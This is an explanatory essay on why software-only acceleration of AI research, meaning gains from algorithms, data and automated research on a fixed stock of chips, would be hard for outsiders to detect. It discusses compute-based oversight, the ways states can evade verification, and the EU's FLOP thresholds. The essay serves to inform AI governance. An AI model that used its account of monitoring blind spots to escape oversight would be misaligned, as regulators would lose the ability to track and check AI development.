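# Why software-only acceleration of AI research is hard to see from outside

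## What outsiders can see of AI development

Software-only acceleration of AI research is faster progress that comes from better algorithms, better data and automated research, while the developer's stock of chips stays the same or grows no faster than before. Outsiders mostly judge what an AI company can do by counting its chips and estimating how much power its data centres draw. These methods may miss an acceleration that doesn't require buying more hardware. Several writers on AI policy think they would, and that the acceleration would leave almost no trace outsiders could observe in power use, chip purchases, published models or test scores.

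### Compute, data and algorithms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers using data or feedback. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, either for customers or for the developer's own research. Both use compute, which can mean the number of calculations a computer performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the hardware that performs them.

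Developers spend most of their research compute budget on work other than the two uses most people know about, training released models and running them. Before the final training run, which produces a released model, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Compute spent on testing research ideas is called experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The final runs' share would probably be larger if measured in FLOP rather than dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

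The three technical inputs to AI progress are compute, data and algorithms, and people supply the skill to combine them. Algorithms are the instructions that turn data into a model, including the model's architecture and the training method. Researchers call an algorithm more efficient if it reaches the same performance with less compute, so a 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the compute needed to a third. Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain since some base year gives "effective compute". "Software" usually covers more than algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* counts every source of progress other than additional compute as software, including data, fine-tuning, the tools built around a model and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers.

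### Why observers watch the hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for watching compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated each input to AI development, and the resulting trained model, on four properties: how easily an outsider can detect it, how easily someone can keep others from using it (excludability), how well it can be measured, and how few suppliers control it.

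| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the judgement of people who favour governing AI through compute, but their reasons are hard to dispute. Chips are physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training when the paper appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking, and the building that houses it needs permits and a grid connection. Anyone with access to the site can count the chips and look up their specifications. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once. The supply chain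 is also narrow, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

Algorithms are intangible. A training method can fit in a few pages of text or a few hundred lines of code, and once it is out, it is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Data is also easy to copy and hard to restrict, though less so than algorithms.

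Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing AI through compute, write that learning this would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns. They also list algorithmic progress among the limits of governing AI through hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that oversight has to include some means of understanding and anticipating algorithmic research itself.

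### Who is watching, and what they see

Public researchers rely on what companies, their suppliers and the press reveal. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is the fullest attempt to estimate how much compute five leading developers use. It draws on power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. The picture is clearest for OpenAI, the only one of the five to have directly disclosed its capacity over time in terms of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind has a wide 90% interval, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and everything else. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's 2025 split between research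 and inference was roughly even, which is about as much detail as is available for a company of this size.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, were legally required to publish their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu call such listing documents their best source so far, but the documents give only totals, months after the money was spent, and do not show what the experiments found. The size of a final training run is a poor substitute for spending figures, because a smaller run can wrongly suggest that a developer is scaling back. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but probably spent more on its development overall, since the company's projected research compute budget had grown from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

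Outside researchers can also test released models, but the scores probably reveal little about the research process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data on automated AI research consists mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of the work AI does inside a company.

Regulators could in principle require companies to disclose more, but so far they have required little. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, officials and academics. It finds that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the two main transparency measures of the time, reveal little about how far companies have automated their research. Officials therefore depend on what the companies volunteer. Some participants with government experience praised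 the companies' willingness to share information informally, but companies can stop sharing it.

Rival states have stronger tools and no need for permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five methods that one country can use on another without its approval:

- satellite and infrared imaging, which can pick up cooling equipment and waste heat;
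- monitoring of energy use, including through grid data obtained by espionage;
- customs records of chip imports;
- tracking of large payments for hardware;
- whistleblowers.

States can evade each of these methods, for example by putting a data centre underground, pumping its heat into a lake or buying chips through shell companies. Even without such evasion, four of the five methods find only hardware, or the money and electricity it needs. Only an insider could report that a company had found a better way to train its models. Analysts can estimate FLOP from energy use, but Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations. They list reviewing a developer's code and interviewing its staff among the methods that require consent.

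Cloud providers are the outsiders closest to the work. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can measure how much power they draw. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and providers would check the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs. A research team that stays within the capacity its company already rents places no new order and starts no large run, so it would not trigger a check. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab run most of their work on their parent companies' machines, without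 an outside provider.

### The claim in four premises

Toner and colleagues describe the worrying possibility that AI research speeds up enormously inside the companies, in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the world. Their workshop reached no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off. There is more agreement that outsiders would have trouble noticing an acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders and policymakers find it difficult to judge how fast research is moving because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

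The argument that the acceleration would leave little footprint rests on four premises.

1. **Software gains need no new hardware.** Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could keep accelerating with hardware held constant, once AI systems can do all the research.
2. **Research experiments are small enough to run on existing clusters.** A company can then test a growing number of ideas without building anything that a satellite or a customs officer would pick up.
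3. **Automated research resembles ordinary inference.** An AI agent that writes and debugs research code is a finished model producing output, as it is when it works for a customer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* even values the agents' work at the company's public price list: $2,400 a day for the median researcher in October 2026.
4. **Published results do not reveal what caused an improvement.** When Anthropic's Mythos model made an unusually large jump in the spring of 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not tell whether research had sped up or whether Anthropic had simply used far more training compute than usual.

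The argument needs all four. For example, if useful experiments had to run at nearly the scale of a final training run, a company trying to speed up its research would have to take chips away from its customers or buy more, and outsiders might notice either move. This is plausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to scale-dependent innovations, methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, so that small tests understate that benefit. If much of the progress comes from these, computing power is a bottleneck for research as well.

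The premise about experiments is also ambiguous, because each experiment may be small while all of them together use a very large amount of compute. The OpenAI figures for 2024 suggest that they do, since about nine tenths of the research compute budget went to something other than final runs. This need not make software-only acceleration visible from outside, because a company that already has billions of dollars' worth of research compute can use it to test better ideas without changing the total, which is what outsiders estimate.

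Even if a premise is weak, outside observers may not gain much, because when the work leaves evidence, someone still has to be able to see it and interpret it correctly.

### Three ways a trace can fail to inform

Sometimes software research leaves no trace that outsiders can see. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available. If they had kept it secret instead of publishing it in 2017, nobody could have detected the advance from chip orders, electricity bills or even better satellite images, at least until a product built on it appeared.

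In other cases the evidence is public but fits several explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at four measures of what models can do and found a speed-up in three. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But within the same few months developers also began to spend more compute on inference and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that scored well. Outsiders can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed to the speed-up.

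In other cases the evidence exists, but the company keeps it private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had still not released them by early November. The article summarises a review by METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are added to the same chart. Anthropic had benchmark scores for those models, and the public learned of them because Anthropic chose to let METR in. Even then, ETV Bharat reports, the company redacted most of the evidence that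 METR had found most informative.

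## How better software raises capability on the same hardware

The premise that software gains need no new hardware rests on the formula for effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose two developers each start with 20,000 H100s, a cluster that draws about 25 megawatts. One buys no more chips, but its methods become 3x as efficient every year. The other keeps its old methods and must buy more chips of the same kind to keep up.

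| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software: chips | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Better software: power | 25 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| More hardware: chips | 20,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| More hardware: power | 25 MW | 75 MW | 225 MW |
| Effective compute of either (start = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose two companies start with the same chips and software. One triples its chips each year, while the other keeps the same chips but improves its software so that training an equally capable model takes a third as much computation each year. After two years the two companies can train equally capable models, but someone who counted chips would conclude that the first had grown ninefold and the second had not grown at all. The threefold software gain is only an illustration, since published estimates of the yearly gain differ severalfold.

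The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but for some innovations the proportion depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A developer with a fixed cluster gets the gain available at that cluster's size, but not the extra gain a larger one would bring. Efficiency gains measured while clusters were growing may therefore overstate what software can do on its own.

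### Where the gains come from

Architecture determines which calculations a model performs on its input. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounted for a 352x gain at the scale of 2023's training runs. They attribute another 3.7x to a change in how developers divide compute between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text, so the same compute could produce a better model. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360x gain they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. The 2023 figures are quite uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments more than 10,000 times smaller, and more than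 100,000 times smaller for LSTMs.

Most of the other changes gave gains of less than 2x. Gundlach and colleagues measured them by reverting individual components of a small Transformer to older versions, including the optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters. Because the gains overlapped, the changes together gave only 7.9x over the LSTM, rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The team takes a further 2x from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Their study stops in 2023. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to bigger architectural changes since then, such as the attention mechanism of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and to a new optimiser called Muon.

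Millidge's main argument is that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how, by 2025, open datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained separate models to predict which pages would improve performance. In Patel and Han's comparison, data changes also helped more than model changes, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

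Developers also use other models to generate training data. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than 30x only if we exclude the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also can't take a developer beyond the best model it has access to, so it explains how developers match existing models with less compute better than it explains progress at the frontier.

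Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on the environments used to train models by reinforcement learning. An outsider might notice this spending in a supplier's revenue, but not by counting chips.

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. It includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen examples. Forethought cites an analysis in which single post-training improvements often raised performance on a particular kind of task as much as five times the training compute would have. Some of these gains increase the compute needed to run the model, since a reasoning model uses inference compute for every intermediate step it writes out.

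Faster code also raises a cluster's output. FlashAttention, a widely used rewrite of the Transformer's central operation, performs the same number of calculations but saves time and energy. Chips spend less time waiting, so a training run finishes sooner. Such gains have a low ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfect code can only double the output.

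More efficient inference lets the same chips serve more customers or run more automated researchers. Developers can store a model's numbers at lower precision, remove parameters that contribute little, send easy questions to a smaller model, or reuse saved intermediate results when an agent rereads the same text. None of this requires a new frontier training run, so the gain can arrive within days.

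AI systems will probably not speed up all of these kinds of work equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to help most where a computer can check the result using little compute, as with faster inference, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Progress could then come in spurts. If two steps each take half of a training run's compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole run, and any further gains must come from the other step.

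### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model from a smaller training run. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, but it used less than GPT-4.5 did.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until the autumn of 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New ways of training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training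 still at $2 million. The size of the reduction varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at programming. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last, because post-training was growing so fast that it would take up a large part of the training budget within about a year.

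Ranking the two models by the size of their final training runs would have put them in the wrong order. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress without more hardware, because its spending on research compute rose by about $4 billion while it worked out how to make the final run smaller.

### Models that hold hardware constant

No company has tried to advance with a fixed stock of chips, so the argument that this is possible rests on modelling. The research organisation Forethought has published two models. Both start when AI systems can do all the research at an AI company and hold computing power constant from then on.

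In Forethought's toy model, one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number of papers rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers.

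Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software progress sustains its own acceleration if r is greater than 1.

Forethought's later simulation adds experiment compute. Research effort combines the work of AI researchers, which grows in proportion to the level of software S, with experiment compute, which stays fixed. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

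S^(λα − β)

where α is the weight of thinking as opposed to experiments, λ reflects how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and β is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, so r = λα/β. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2.

At those values, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed comes from an assumed jump at the start, when the company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that this multiplies the pace of software progress by somewhere between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. It also assumes that the company never pauses for safety or legal checks, and that software hits a limit after efficiency gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

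The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. These are years of overall AI progress. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of it would require six years' worth of software gains.

Forethought doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers, because its estimate of r depends on a series of adjustments that are partly guesswork. It started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, doubled this because efficient training also makes models more capable, and raised it to about 4 to include post-training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger clusters to design methods for, and to 1.2 because returns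 would worsen as the easy improvements ran out. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

Epoch AI objects that such models credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up training. Forethought tried to correct for this by reducing its estimate from 3 to 1.7, but it again based the size of the reduction on image recognition. Epoch AI also thinks software has improved faster than these models assume, which would raise r. On balance, it considers a software explosion less likely than it used to, but not impossible.

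Two possible bottlenecks remain in dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

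Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a more capable model raises research productivity, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration could sustain itself on fixed compute only if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9% per point. This suggests that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although they think the feedback loop is getting stronger.

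The premise does not require a self-sustaining loop, however. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Progress slows from then on, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, with no new chips. A temporary speed-up of that size would make estimates based on hardware badly wrong.

### What remains visible

Many software gains reach users only after the developer has trained a new model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and treats this as the main delay in software progress, although fine-tuning takes much less time. Large training runs would therefore continue during an acceleration, and outsiders can sometimes find them. Epoch AI used satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000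 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

The run took 3.6 million chip-days if both low figures are right and 16.5 million if both high figures are right. The high estimate is more than four times the low one, and that factor is larger than the yearly software gain in the example above. Even exact figures would reveal only the physical compute, not whether the run used last year's methods or ones three times as efficient.

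A developer can also use some of its gains to shorten training. In a variant of its simulation, Forethought halves the length of training runs every time the pace of software progress doubles, and the chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changes. An observer who could tell individual runs apart might notice them getting shorter. But on a busy cluster, other work would probably use the chips as soon as a run ended, so total power draw would stay about the same.

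Cheaper and better AI may also lead companies to buy more chips, which would be highly visible from outside. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. They consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. Forethought also expects computing power to keep growing during a software explosion, and assumes it stays constant only to be conservative.

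Better software can lead to more chip purchases, which outsiders may notice, but they would have trouble linking those purchases to software. Purchases also rise when investors are optimistic or a product sells well, and orders prompted by better software come after the improvement. By then, an outsider could easily credit the new chips with earlier progress that came from software.

### Legal thresholds stated in FLOP

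Rising efficiency also weakens rules that use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

If better methods cut the compute needed to train a model by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying well below the threshold. A single change can have the same effect. With the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI describes, a model that once took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take a little over 5 × 10^24.

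The Act partly accounts for this. It counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the total, allows the Commission to designate models below the threshold, and provides for changing the threshold when algorithms improve. But to lower the threshold by the right amount, the Commission would have to know how fast efficiency was rising, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

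The threshold has a different weakness at the top of the range, where it doesn't reflect improvements in software. A developer whose cluster can handle runs of 10^26 FLOP is already above the threshold, so the presumption applies to each new model. If the developer's methods improve 3x a year, the model it trains two years later has nine times the effective compute, but the developer still reports 10^26 FLOP.

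## How much computing power algorithm research needs

Better software can replace new chips only if the experiments needed to develop it can run on the chips a developer already has. Readers can check this for published methods, because researchers usually report which models they trained and often what hardware they used.

### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed the 36 pre-training innovations used in five models. Two of these, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and the other three were earlier models that those two build on. Barnett included a method if a developer had used it, regardless of how often other researchers cited it. The innovations range from the Transformer to ways of splitting one training run across thousands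 of chips.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only to test the effect of removing a component. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. He recorded hardware capacity (how many operations per second the chips could perform) separately, because some methods need many chips for a very short time. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a whole model.

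Barnett found that about half of the innovations needed less total compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the limit on total compute at around 10^21 FLOP, and 18 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's table fall below it. The two groups only partly overlap, and going by the table, only about a third of the innovations stay within both the compute and hardware limits. For example, one method for splitting up training took almost no FLOP but needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

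An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 in a day. So an innovation that takes 10^21 FLOP needs

10^21 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 12 H100-days

at full speed. Chips rarely reach full speed. At 40% of it, which is a reasonable guess for a training run, the figure is 29 H100-days. Eight H100s would need less than four days. They make up 0.04% of a 20,000-chip cluster and draw about 10 kilowatts.

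The table below applies the same 40% to other entries on Barnett's list, on the assumption that the work spreads evenly over all the chips. Multi-token prediction, the entry that needed the most computing power, trains a model to predict several tokens at once (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads). The last row uses the 30.84 million chip-hours that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

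| Job | H100-days | On 8 H100s | On 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer experiments (4 × 10^19 FLOP) | 1.2 | 3.5 hours | 5 seconds |
| An innovation at 10^21 FLOP | 29 | 3.6 days | 2 minutes |
| Multi-token prediction (3.85 × 10^23 FLOP) | 11,000 | 3.8 years | 13 hours |
| All 36 innovations together (1.5 × 10^24 FLOP) | 43,000 | 15 years | 2 days |
| Final training run of Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 million | 440 years | 64 days |

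A cluster of 20,000 H100s could repeat every published experiment on the list in about two days. But Barnett counts only what appeared in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests that showed a method still worked in larger models. He calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The researchers may have needed less than his figures, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly.

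Rented at $3 an hour, 43,000 H100-days cost about $3 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, outside its final training runs. Some of that paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, but this rough comparison suggests that published experiments are probably still a small fraction of what a large company spends on finding out what works.

The experiments are also growing. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP. That would take ten years on eight H100s, or a day and a half on 20,000.

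### The NanoGPT speedrun

The clearest public example of software gains on fixed hardware is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Training ends when its average error on unseen web text falls to 3.28, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4% for the correct next token.

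In May 2024 this training run took about 45 minutes. By 2026, 82 recorded improvements had made it 33 times as fast, cutting the time to less than two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* The contributors used the same number and type of chips throughout.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) reproduces the project's list of early records, with the change behind each. One of the most important changes was the Muon optimiser, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The changes that an optimiser makes to a layer after each batch of text form a matrix, and a few directions in that matrix tend to dominate. Muon evens them out, so that the model also learns from the weaker directions. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation that takes five rounds of matrix multiplication and adds less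 than 2% to the running time. With Muon, the model learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text.

Another step cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by changing attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. The old code split the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and compared each token with all the earlier ones in its block. The new code used FlexAttention, a tool that computes only the comparisons the programmer specifies, so it could handle sequences of 64,000 tokens. Five days later a contributor saved another 22 seconds by comparing each token only with those a short distance before it at the start of training, and increasing that distance as training went on.

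A later entry switched the model's last layer to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes faster than 16-bit ones. With two smaller changes, this cut the time from 3.4 to 3.14 minutes. But almost all of the overall 15-fold speed-up came from learning more per token. The 45-minute run used 10 billion tokens, and the three-minute run used 0.73 billion, a 14-fold cut. The rules forbid contributors from changing the training data, so the speed-up excludes what may be the largest source of software progress.

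The project's founder admits that some of these tricks won't work in larger models. He tested the methods of October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched an earlier reproduction of GPT-2 at 2.5 times lower cost. On the small model, the same methods had made training between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that much of the gain remained after a 12-fold increase in size. According to *Aster* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a much larger model.

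METR (2026) cautioned in April that the record shows only ideas that worked, and that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. In July METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement had cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If all eight chips had run for those 16 hours at $3 an hour each, they would have cost about $380. Labour was therefore the larger expense. Automation could reduce it, although the AI agents that METR tested improved the record by 1.5% at most.

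Even in an open competition, progress can be hard to follow. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. Many of the new methods had appeared only in the project's code. A company would keep that code private, and its eight chips would draw the same power before and after the speedup.

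### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas, because some ideas save a larger share of compute at larger scale. This is true of the two innovations behind most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

To measure this, they trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without four improvements made after 2017. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each type and size, the team looked for the best learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Then they fitted curves showing how fast the errors fell as compute rose.

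The curves for the modern and retro Transformers were nearly parallel, so the four later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM's errors fell more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew with compute. The team directly measured advantages of 7.9x and 29x. The advantage reaches about 77x at the scale of 2017, and 352x at the scale of 2023 if the curves continue that far. All the progress in the team's reconstruction may amount to only 20x for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, which is less than chips improved over a decade, but it amounts to 3,360x for someone training at the scale of 2023.

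These figures depend heavily on how well the LSTMs worked. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap.

If they are right, though, someone with eight H100s can't easily tell a great idea from a modest one. The other large innovation in their account shows how small experiments can mislead. It replaced a 2020 formula from OpenAI researchers that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022, with experiments that took about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's count. Half of the innovations he studied took less than a hundredth of that.

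Small tests can mislead in both directions. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better, and researchers who tested only small models would discard these methods. Scher cites experienced developers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. Researchers therefore have to validate their ideas in larger runs, which Scher argues makes their work easier to detect.

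This is the best objection to the premise that experiments are small, and I think it's right that small tests aren't enough for validation.

Discovering an algorithmic improvement can take less compute than measuring its full effect. The Transformer brought the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, yet its experiments were among the least compute-intensive on Barnett's list, at about one H100-day. Its advantage was already large at the scale its inventors could run, so they could recognize it without measuring the full 352x gain.

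Validation also looks less demanding relative to the capacity of a large cluster. Testing a promising idea in a training run 1% the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would take about 13,000 H100-days, or 15 hours on 20,000 H100s. The Chinchilla experiments would take less than four hours on the same cluster.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then discover far better algorithms, but capability would stop rising until the developer had more chips. They also suggest that the historical pattern may have another explanation, which is that developers found methods that favour large scale because they were busy scaling up. With a fixed cluster, they might look for methods that suit it. The speedrun offers some support for this, since its contributors found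 a 33-fold gain with no prospect of more chips.

### Whether compute limits automated research

Even if every experiment fits on the cluster, thousands of automated researchers may want to run more experiments than it can handle. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. In a simple version, the pace of software progress Y depends on research compute K and research labour L:

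Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three equal 1 today, and ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many researchers the company adds. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit the pace to roughly six times today's. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

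In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected figures on pay, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards compute, the two are good substitutes.

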